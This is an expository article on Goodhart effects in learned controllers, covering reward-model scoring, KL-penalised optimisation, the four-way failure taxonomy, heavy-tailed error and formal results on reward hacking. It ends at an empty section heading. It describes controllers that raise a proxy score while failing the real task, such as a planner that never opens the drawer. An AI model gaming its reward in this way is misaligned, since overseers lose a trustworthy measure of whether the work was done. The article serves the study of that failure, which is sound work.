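# Detecting Goodhart Effects in Learned Controllers

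## Proxies, controllers and optimisation pressure

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a measure breaks its link to the thing it stands for. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) provides a simple example, in which a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. A person watched pairs of short clips of the arm and said which was better, or that they couldn't tell. A small neural network learned to predict those answers, and a planner then chose movements for the arm that the network would score highly.

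The arm's planning software is the *controller*, a system that repeatedly chooses actions to steer something. The open drawer is the *target*, which is what the designers want, whether or not they can easily measure it. The network's score is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that the controller optimises in place of the target. Judgements of good and bad behaviour reach a controller through a *label channel*. Here the channel is one person's answers to 300 comparisons; in other systems, a model or an automatic checker does the judging. The network that predicts the person's answers is a *learned scorer*, which most of the literature calls a reward model.

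The planner starts from a policy that Bakshi and Bose trained to imitate ten scripted demonstrations. This cloned policy is the *reference controller*, meaning the controller before anyone optimises it against the proxy. At each step, the planner takes the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps, makes 256 noisy copies of it and scores each copy. It then averages the copies, giving more weight to those with higher scores, executes the first action of the average, and replans from the arm's new position. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Lowering it raises the *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard the controller optimises the proxy. Training a policy for longer or giving it a bigger network also raises the pressure. With the temperature set much lower, the planner never opened the drawer in 20 runs, whereas the cloned policy alone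 opened it in all ten of its runs.

### From comparisons to a score

A pile of comparisons is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each clip a number $r$ and makes the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B depend on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

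Suppose the scorer gives A a 2 and B a 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance of preferring A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. A surprising answer therefore moves the scores more than an expected one. Bakshi and Bose treated "can't tell" as a target of one half, which pulls the two scores together.

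The formula uses only the differences between clips' scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 40 means nothing by itself. The model also assumes that a single number per clip can account for all of a person's choices, including inconsistent ones, which is convenient but not always true. More importantly for what follows, the labels constrain the network only on clips that people compared and on similar clips. The network will still output a score for footage of the arm doing something new, even though no label constrains that score.

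### How far the controller has moved

Temperature is a setting on one kind of planner. To compare pressures more generally, researchers often measure how far the optimised controller's behaviour has moved from the reference controller's, and the standard yardstick is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). If $q(x)$ is the probability that the reference controller does $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the optimised controller does, then

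$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier each behaviour has become under the optimised controller, averaged over what that controller does. If the reference controller gives equal probability to 256 plans, the divergence is 0 when the optimised controller does the same, $\ln 16$ (about 2.8) when it spreads its probability evenly over the best 16, and $\ln 256$ (about 5.5) when it always picks the best one. The divergence is never negative, it changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places, and it becomes infinite if the optimised controller does something that the reference controller never would. It doesn't measure the direction of the change, so it can be the same whether optimisation has made the controller more or less likely to open a drawer.

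The drawer planner's temperature, $\lambda$, sets how heavily this distance is penalised. The planner's weights, which are proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, maximise the average score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from equal weighting. Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use an objective of the same form. If two plans' scores differ by one point, then at $\lambda = 3$, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, the better-scored plan gets 1.4 times the weight of the other. At $\lambda = 0.01$, their hard search, the ratio is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, so the other plan gets almost no weight.

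The amount of search a controller does, such as the number of plans it considers, is a poor measure of how far it has pushed its proxy or inputs to extremes. David Manheim (2019), in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, points out that a long search may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient. Gradient descent, the method behind most neural-network training, evaluates few points compared with a fine grid search, yet it can reach points that a grid would need enormous resolution to find. Manheim suggests worrying instead about extreme values, meaning either a proxy score far above what most options get or inputs that are unusually large or small.

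### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

In the early 1970s central banks began to adopt targets for the money supply, which they could perhaps manage in order to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had, until then, kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart, who recalls the episode in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

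At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart said, half-jokingly, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody places pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference and printed the papers in 1976, lists Goodhart's paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to the law. Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and never expected people to use it seriously.

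The version most people know is later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is the number that people have orders to hit. In the drawer case that would be the score, not the open drawer.)

Goodhart described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities, while Strathern's sentence mentions only one quantity and allows no exceptions. Goodhart's wording is more useful for examining a controller because the relationship can be measured, by recording the proxy and the target under light pressure and again under heavy pressure, then checking whether they still move together. Neither sentence, read strictly, implies that the target gets worse, since a measure can become useless while the thing it stood for stays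 the same. *Over-optimisation* is the harmful range of pressure in which the proxy still rises while the target falls. Whether a controller ever enters that range depends partly on how large the proxy's worst errors are.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart failures into four kinds, starting from an earlier list by Scott Garrabrant. The kinds often occur together but require different tests.

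*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus a random error. Choosing the option with the highest proxy value then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the winner's lead is real on average, so a plan that scores 2 points above the mean is expected to be worth 1 point more than the mean. In the drawer case, part of the top plan's score out of 256 comes from the scorer's errors. This happens with any inexact proxy, but in the simple model it does little harm, since a higher score still means a better plan on average. A controller can therefore do worse than its score predicted without having a more serious fault.

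In *extremal* failure, selecting for very high proxy values takes the controller outside the ordinary range in which the proxy tracked the target. Either the learned relationship was an approximation too crude to hold at the extremes, or the world works differently there. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds they were designed for. In the arm's case, the planner moves the hand into a corner of the workspace that no labelled clip showed, where the scorer's output happens to be high.

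In *causal* failure, the proxy did correlate with the goal, but acting on the proxy breaks the correlation. *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding ring sales, which predict births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might restrict the sale of rings, but couples would still marry and have children without them. For the arm, suppose that in the labelled clips a hand resting at the handle usually went with an opening drawer. A planner could then get the score by holding the hand at the handle while the drawer stays shut.

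Causal and extremal failures are easy to confuse. In Manheim's example, someone who wants a full cup of water and keeps pouring past the brim has an extremal failure, while someone who cracks the cup by moving it against a wall to catch more water has a causal one, which took hardly any optimisation pressure. Old recordings can help to tell which has happened. If the target was high in past episodes where the proxy was high for reasons unrelated to the controller, but is not high when the controller drives the proxy to the same level, then the intervention broke the link between proxy and target.

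*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with different aims. For example, drivers who learn that a traffic signal favours whichever approach has a car on its sensor will creep forward onto the sensor. The sensor readings then become a less accurate measure of the queues because the signal relies on them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original version of this list, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be anything the original law was about. The second objection looks historically correct, since the central banks' problem was not measurement noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original discussion. The regressional category is still useful in practice, because it is the benign explanation that an examiner has to rule out before reporting one of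 the others.

### Does the law apply to controllers?

Goodhart's law began with a control problem. Central banks were steering an economy through repeated decisions, each starting from where the last had left it. The law's wording even includes the word "control", yet two researchers who have thought hard about the subject disagree over whether it applies to control at all.

The disagreement grew out of a distinction that Abram Demski (2019) drew in *Selection vs Control* between two things that people call optimisation. A *selection* process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final choice. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a candidate and scores it. Evaluating an option now does not change how good any option will be later. A *control* process follows only one path. A heat-seeking missile steers using its sensor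 readings, and every correction changes which corrections remain possible. A thermostat is also a control process, though a much simpler one.

An examiner can judge a selection process by comparing its output with an option drawn at random from the same set. A controller only ever takes one path, so it has no such ready comparison, and the examiner has to decide what it would have done unoptimised. Demski did not formally define the two categories and reported still being somewhat confused about them at the end of the essay.

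Manheim argued that the variants affect selection and control differently. A controller can sample a state only by entering it, and may be unable to return. An engineer who simulates a thousand rocket designs can discard 999 of them, but a rocket in flight cannot undo an engine firing. On this view, regressional and extremal failures are mainly a danger for selection, while causal failures matter most in control. A controller's actions can change the regularities it relies on, so that it keeps acting on a model that no longer fits the system.

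Demski's first reply went further, suggesting that Goodhart's law might apply only to selection processes, with causal Goodhart as a possible exception. He reasoned that a Goodhart effect needs a proxy to compare with the target. A selection process has an explicit proxy, the function it evaluates, but a pure controller need not contain any such function. An observer who watches a controller steer reliably towards some outcome concludes that the outcome is its goal, but that goal is the observer's interpretation, so it is unclear what the proxy would be. If somebody did find an explicit objective inside the controller, Demski thought the most likely explanation would be that the controller was running a search, and the law would apply to that search. Reinforcement learning was an awkward case, because the controller learns from a definite reward signal, which does determine what it is responding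 to.

Manheim accepted some of this but held that the connections were worth keeping, especially for causal failures. Demski then partly retreated, saying that the categories might apply to controllers after all, but in a more complicated way, because it is less clear what it means to point a controller at a proxy than to point a search at one. Both presented their views as tentative, and the exchange did not settle the question.

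Much of the dispute does not apply to learned controllers. Demski's objection applied to controllers with no proxy, and a learned controller always has one, either in its planner or in the code that trained it. Demski also noted that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programs do. Each chess game is a control problem, and a selection process chooses each move.

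The drawer planner has the same structure. Within one step it performs selection, because all 256 plans start from the same arm position and scoring one doesn't affect the others. An examiner can read the proxy value of every plan, including those that got almost no weight, and in a simulator can also read the true value. Across steps it performs control, because the first action moves the arm and the next 256 plans start from the new position. After 150 steps the arm may be somewhere the labelled clips never covered, even if every choice looked reasonable.

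A controller that uses search should therefore be examined as both a selector and a controller. Demski measures it as a selector by how well it picks good options within its own model, and as a controller by how well it does in the real environment. An examiner who checks only how it ranks plans will miss failures that arise between steps. Checking only whether the task succeeded will not show whether the scorer misranked the plans or well-ranked plans failed during execution.

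A policy network that runs without search is harder to examine because the selection happened earlier, in training, when the optimiser adjusted the network's parameters to raise the score. An examiner can still compare the proxy in the training code with the target in the world. But there are no rejected plans to inspect, and the examiner must get lower-pressure versions of the controller from another source, such as copies the developers saved during training.

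## Predicting when harder optimisation will hurt

If we write $\eta$ for $1/\lambda$, the drawer planner's weights are proportional to $e^{\eta \cdot \text{score}}$, and $\eta$ measures the optimisation pressure, from zero upwards. The planner's gentle search had an $\eta$ of about 0.33 and its hard search an $\eta$ of 100. KL-penalised training of language models has the same objective, so an examiner who knows how this reweighting affects the target can predict something about both kinds of controller before the search or training starts.

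### The covariance rule

Let $q(x)$ be the reference controller's probability of behaviour $x$, $S(x)$ its proxy value and $T(x)$ its target value. At pressure $\eta$ the probability becomes

$$p_\eta(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{\eta S(x)}}{Z(\eta)}, \qquad Z(\eta) = \sum_x q(x)\,e^{\eta S(x)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The mean target is $\sum_x q(x)\,T(x)\,e^{\eta S(x)}/Z(\eta)$. Differentiating the numerator with respect to $\eta$ brings down a factor of $S$. The quotient rule then subtracts the mean target times $Z'/Z$, which is the mean proxy:

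$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[T] = \mathbb{E}_\eta[TS] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[T]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[S] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(T, S)$$

A little more pressure raises the mean target exactly when proxy and target correlate positively under the current weights, and lowers it when they correlate negatively. Bakshi and Bose prove this for their planner. Replacing $T$ with $S$ in the covariance gives the variance of the proxy, which is never negative, so the mean proxy does not fall even if the mean target does. Developers usually report the correlation from the reference controller's behaviour or from a set of labelled clips, which determines the slope only at $\eta = 0$.

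An example with four plans shows how much can change after that. Their proxy values are 0, 2, 3 and 4, and their target values are 0, 2, 3 and −4, so the scorer is exactly right about the first three plans and badly wrong about the fourth. The reference controller starts with weights of 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.01, so it almost never chooses the fourth plan.

| $\eta$ | Weight on fourth plan | Mean proxy | Mean target | Covariance |
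|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.71 | 2.27 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 3.34 | 0.40 | −1.66 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 3.82 | −2.72 | −1.05 |

At the start, the correlation between proxy and target is 0.82, which most developers would welcome. The mean target peaks near $\eta = 0.95$, where the covariance crosses zero, and by $\eta = 3$ it is well below its starting value. The scorer stays the same throughout. It always overrates the fourth plan by 8 points, but when that plan has a weight of 0.01, the error hardly affects any average.

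*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that draw several answers and use the proxy to choose among them. Its theorem covers families of distributions in which more pressure steadily shifts probability towards higher proxy scores, as exponential reweighting does. Under the theorem, the mean target changes direction at most once as pressure increases, which leaves four possible curves: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise and then a fall, or a fall and then a rise.

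As stated, the theorem covers any bounded target, which is too broad. If we add a fifth plan with proxy 6, target 5 and a starting weight of one in ten million, the mean target rises, falls to about −1.75 near $\eta = 4.7$, and then climbs towards 5. Under exponential reweighting, the mean target does change direction only once if the target, as a function of the proxy, changes direction at most once. Few examiners will know whether their controller meets this condition, so one measurement at low pressure and one at high pressure cannot establish the shape of the curve between them.

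### Working it out from the reference controller

The rule describes the slope at one pressure. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the whole gain in one expression. Let $w(x) = e^{\eta S(x)}/Z(\eta)$ be the factor by which reweighting multiplies a behaviour's probability. The new mean target is the average of $wT$ under the reference controller, and $w$ itself averages one, so

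$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[T] - \mathbb{E}_0[T] = \mathrm{Cov}_0(T, w)$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the reference controller. An examiner can sample its behaviours, score them with the proxy, have people rate the same samples on the target, and compute the expected gain or loss at any $\eta$ without training anything.

The formula describes an ideal optimiser. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with it on safety and summarisation tasks, picking the best of several sampled answers came close to the theoretical limit, while three common training algorithms fell well short. A trained controller may also have moved in a different direction from the ideal optimiser, so the forecast is more reliable for search than for training.

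Rare behaviours are a worse problem because a sample can miss them entirely. A sample of 100 plans from the four-plan controller contains no copy of the fourth plan 37% of the time. The estimate would then predict that the target rises towards 3 at every pressure, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error. Running the scorer usually takes much less work than judging the target, so an examiner can draw several thousand behaviours, score them all, and have people judge the highest-scoring ones, which pressure will favour.

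Sometimes an examiner knows only roughly how wrong the scorer is. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of its error across the reference controller's behaviours, and $s$ the standard deviation of the factors $w$. Bakshi and Bose show that the true gain differs from the proxy's gain by at most $\sigma_e s$. In the four-plan example, $\sigma_e$ is 0.80. At $\eta = 3$, $s$ is 3.68 and the proxy gains 1.65, so the bound allows a loss of up to 1.29. The actual loss is 1.21, close to this limit. Once $\sigma_e$ reaches the standard deviation of the scores, no reweighting can guarantee a gain, although it may still produce one.

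### Error that only shrinks the gain

Now suppose the proxy is the target plus an independent error: $S = T + e$, with $e$ independent of $T$. The weight $e^{\eta S}$ splits into a factor for the target and a factor for the error, so the two stay independent after reweighting. The covariance of $T$ with $S$ then equals the variance of $T$, which cannot be negative, so the mean target never falls as $\eta$ increases. At each $\eta$, it equals the mean target that a perfect scorer would have achieved.

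For normal distributions the sums are short. If the target has variance $\sigma_T^2$ and the error $\sigma_e^2$, pressure $\eta$ raises the mean target by $\eta\sigma_T^2$ and the mean proxy by $\eta(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. The real share of the proxy's gain is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

When the target and error variances are equal, half of the proxy's gain is a gain in the target, as in the regressional example. When the error variance is nine times the target's, the share falls to a tenth. Independent Gaussian error can make this share arbitrarily small but never negative. The error also makes the controller move further for the same gain in the target, since the KL divergence is $\eta^2(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2)/2$.

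Errors in a real scorer are seldom independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two correlate while keeping both normal. They model pressure as a threshold: keep only the options whose proxy exceeds $m$, then raise $m$. If the target has variance $a$, the error variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the mean target of the surviving options approaches

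$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m$$

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. Without correlation, the selected plans' true value is on average 0.8 of their proxy score. With $c = 0.4$ the factor falls to 0.68, because the scorer overrates good plans and part of a high score is therefore error. With $c = -0.4$ it rises to 1.33, because the scorer underrates good plans and a plan must be better than its score suggests to score well. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume $a > b$, which keeps the numerator positive. Without that assumption, a large error that runs against the target can make the numerator negative, but then proxy and target correlate negatively from the start and a pilot sample will reveal it. When the quantities are jointly normal, the expected true value cannot first rise and then fall as optimisation gets harder.

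Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that the correlation between proxy and target among the survivors can shrink to zero even as the survivors' mean target value keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In such a case, an examiner who looked only at the best-scoring plans could find almost no correlation and wrongly report over-optimisation.

### Heavy tails

All of this requires the average of $e^{\eta e}$ to be finite. It is infinite when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $x$. Normal errors have light tails, but an error whose chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$ has a heavy tail, and a single draw can be far larger than every other draw in the sample.

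In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse several tail shapes, mostly assuming that error and goal are independent. They select the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by proxy and examine how the expected goal changes as $\alpha$ shrinks. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises to a plateau. Further selection then neither helps nor harms, which they call a weak Goodhart effect. When the error follows a power law, with probability density falling as $x^{-\beta}$ for $\beta$ above 3, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply to its value without selection. They call this a strong Goodhart effect, in which proxy and goal correlate negatively among the selected options for some values of $\alpha$.

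The negative correlation arises because, among power-law errors of at least $x$, the average excess over $x$ is proportional to $x$. An option with a poor goal value needs a larger error to reach the score threshold, so if it gets there, it tends to overshoot by more. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to bad options with very large errors.

The goal's tail also matters. If goal and error both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, extreme scores usually come from extremely good options, and the correlation among the top options approaches one. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative, though this may take very strong selection. In one of their examples, it happens only when about one option in four million is selected.

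For heavy-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit of selecting no smaller a fraction of the options than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about half of the options, and at 0.99 about 14%. Selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. Their one-in-four-million example shows how cautious this limit can be, so it is more useful as a reminder that a correlation of 0.9 justifies only weak selection than as an operating limit.

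A KL penalty does not reliably protect against Goodhart effects when the proxy has a heavy tail under the reference controller, even though it keeps the learned controller close to behaviour for which the proxy works. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in this case, some controller achieves an arbitrarily high mean proxy value with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

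A controller can raise its mean proxy score while staying close to the reference controller by behaving normally almost always and very rarely doing something with an extremely high score. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ under the reference controller is $1/t^3$. A controller that scores above a million once in 100,000 runs raises its mean proxy by more than 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same increase would require a divergence of about 10, because such scores would be far rarer under the reference controller. A light-tailed target can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero, so the controller gets an enormous proxy score but does essentially no better at the job than the reference.

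Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" in their title to mean that the gain vanishes, not that the controller becomes worse than it was. Their theorem shows that such controllers exist, but not that training finds them. They think that training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a set value, because the controller can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme.

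They also looked for heavy tails in real learned scorers. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter scorer, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. A search for high-scoring text found some, but it was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the mean score by less than 0.03. Starling's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens gave ambiguous evidence. On balance these scorers looked light-tailed, and according to the theory, independent light-tailed error is harmless. Yet earlier experiments on language models had found that target quality fell under optimisation pressure.

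### Error that depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is the assumption that fails, and surprisingly little dependence can cause trouble. In their counterexample, the target is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer adds normal noise with variance 4 when the target lies between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But only middling plans receive noise, and a very high score is much more likely to come from noise than from excellence, so extreme scores go mostly to middling plans.

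As the threshold rises without bound, the mean target tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because the better noisy plans still need less favourable error to pass the threshold. Before that, ordinary over-optimisation occurs even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed. The mean target of the selected plans falls from 0.74 to 0.32 as the threshold moves from about 1 to 4, and only then rises slowly towards 1.

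When the error has heavy tails, its dependence on the goal can do far more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is slightly heavier where the goal is worse. Selecting hard on the proxy then drives the expected goal to minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance at each value of the goal would not reveal the problem.

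A lighter tail does not always mean less harm, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example with an exponential goal and a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection pushes the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Knowing whether a scorer's errors have light or heavy tails is therefore useful only with some idea of which behaviours tend to produce those errors.

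Feedback between a controller and its surroundings can cause such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommender whose user's stated taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose among recommenders underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 randomly generated recommenders, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the recommender that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The best one available scored 56,539 on the goal. The simulation is a toy, but the same mistake is realistic when testing a controller on recorded data, which does not change in response to what the controller does.

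### Proxies that can never mislead

Another option, besides estimating how the errors are distributed, is to look for a proxy that is safe under any optimiser. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a target *hackable* if they rank some pair of controllers in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and switching to a controller that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the target.

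Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be either unhackable or hackable. Rewarding every room with 1 is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

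The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a controller may also randomise freely among its actions, no useful proxy is unhackable. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all controllers exactly as the target does, or if the proxy or the target is constant and so ranks all controllers equally.

A controller's expected total reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, usually with later steps counting for less. These frequencies form a list of numbers, and any reward function defines a direction in the space of such lists. Controllers further along that direction earn more reward. If the proxy's direction differs from the target's, even by one degree, some small change in the frequencies increases one reward while decreasing the other. A controller that randomises can make small changes in every available direction.

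The result does not hold for a finite set of controllers, for which Skalse and colleagues show that some non-trivial unhackable pair always exists. A given developer's proxy may not belong to such a pair, but someone choosing among ten saved copies of a controller can check by measuring both quantities on all ten and looking for reversals.

Hackability is of little use for forecasting because almost every proxy is hackable. A proxy meets the definition if a harmful step exists anywhere, whether or not an optimiser would take it, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test, counting a controller as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it worse on the target than a base policy such as typical human driving. The four-plan controller meets this test from about $\eta = 2.1$. Between 0.95 and 2.1, more pressure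 already does harm, but the controller still beats its reference. An examiner who claims "reward hacking" should state whether this means that more pressure does harm or that the controller does worse than its reference, since developers might accept one claim and not the other.

### The geometry of a decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same space to explain why the target often rises before it falls. The paper calls a controller's list of frequencies its *occupancy measure*. Because the environment limits which states can follow which, the achievable occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Each corner belongs to a controller that never randomises.

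An optimiser that starts inside this solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest will follow the proxy's own direction until it hits a wall. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the target's direction, the target rises too. At the wall, the optimiser can still raise the proxy by sliding along the wall, but it is now moving in a different direction, and the target may fall.

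Suppose the angle between proxy and target is 60 degrees, and the perpendicular to the wall is 30 degrees from the proxy, on the same side as the target. Sliding one unit along the wall raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the target by 0.5. If the perpendicular is instead 80 degrees from the proxy, the same slide raises the proxy by 0.98 and the target by 0.34. In two dimensions, the target falls when the proxy is closer in angle to the wall's perpendicular than to the target, so a smaller angle between proxy and target is safer.

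Karwowski and colleagues also prove that each unit of movement gains less proxy reward as optimisation continues. The optimiser hits later walls closer to head-on, so the target reward is more likely to decline under high optimisation pressure. They use the same geometry to derive a stopping rule for developers who can put a limit on the angle between the proxy and target rewards.

To compare declines across tasks, they rescale the target so that the worst possible controller scores 0 and the best scores 1. The *normalised drop height* is the highest target value reached at any pressure minus the value at full pressure. A controller that climbs from 0.4 to 0.7 and finishes at 0.55 has a drop height of 0.15, and one whose target never falls has a drop height of 0. The four-plan example, pushed to the limit, has a drop height of 0.90. An examiner should separately report whether the controller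 finished above or below its starting point, because the drop height doesn't show this.

They then measured how common such drops are in small simulated worlds: grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and worlds with random connections and up to 512 states. For each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure using exact planning, so poor training could not cause a decline. Of 30,400 cases, 19.3% had a drop height above zero.

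The 19.3% figure counts every drop, however small, and depends on the mixture of worlds, rewards and proxies that the researchers chose to sample, so it is not the chance that a given controller will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues mention an earlier study by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings, but that share depends just as much on its designers' choices. Random blends also differ from the proxies people write, which tend to be right in familiar situations and badly wrong in a few strange ones. A single angle for the whole world averages over both kinds of situation. The experiment does show that a decline can occur without a learned scorer, noisy labels or an adversary, and that most imperfect proxies in these worlds caused no decline even at full optimisation pressure.

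### How far the general arguments reach

Some writers think harm is the normal result of optimising any proxy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of the features. When the proxy is at its maximum, every feature it omits is at its lowest possible value, because any resources used on those features could have gone to the ones it includes.

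Whether that is bad depends on where things started. In Neth's example the target is happiness plus beauty, $x + y$, with a budget of $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is happiness alone. Full optimisation ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, where the target is 4.25. Starting from $x = y = 3$, with a target of 6, this is a serious loss. Starting from $x = y = 2$, with a target of 4, it is a small gain. (If beauty stays at 2 until the budget runs out, the target passes through 6 on the way, so the controller has over-optimised and still come out ahead.)

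Neth criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general condition for harm on two grounds. It guarantees a loss only if the neglected features can fall low enough, and it excludes any target that has a worst possible value, even though proxies can fail for those targets too. Neth instead requires that the starting point have some of a neglected feature, and that every outcome that reduces this feature to its minimum be worse than the starting point. Optimising the proxy must then end in a loss, but the argument does not establish how soon.

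This condition is more plausible for an economy or a university department than for an untrained robot, which starts near the lowest possible performance and cannot get much worse. It is much more plausible for a competent reference controller. The cloned drawer policy already opened the drawer every time, so almost any large change in its behaviour was likely to make it worse.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that avoiding the strong Goodhart effect requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. For general-purpose AI, the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so they regard the strong effect as a plausible default. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tails or predict the point at which further optimisation starts to hurt, so they conclude that developers need a principled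 limit on optimisation. They acknowledge that the tail theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

People who cannot define a good summary can still say which of two is better. The covariance formula needs only such judgements, put on a common scale, for a sample of behaviours, so the tails may be knowable even when nobody can write the goal down. Pessimism about knowing the tails is better founded for behaviours that the reference controller almost never produces. No sample of practical size will contain a failure that the controller produces once in a billion runs, yet enough optimisation pressure can make that failure routine.

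*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows how optimisation pressure affects whether a proxy helps or hurts. One theorem is that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than a policy that ignores it, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that even a proxy with very little information can produce a gain if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Both results are consistent with nearly everything above, including the four plans, where the same scorer helps at $\eta = 0.5$ and is ruinous at 5.

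Some conditions limit the harm or rule it out. If a proxy's error never exceeds $\delta$ for any behaviour available to the controller, the behaviour it ranks highest is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one. Independent light-tailed error does no harm at any optimisation pressure, and neither does error with a thinner power-law tail than the goal's. These guarantees depend on properties of the error that high average accuracy does not establish. An examiner who can show only that proxy and target agree on the reference controller's typical behaviour can defensibly predict that light pressure will probably help. How much more pressure would still help depends on how accurate the proxy is on the rare behaviours it scores highest, and checking that requires measuring the target without using the proxy.

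## Measuring the target separately from the proxy

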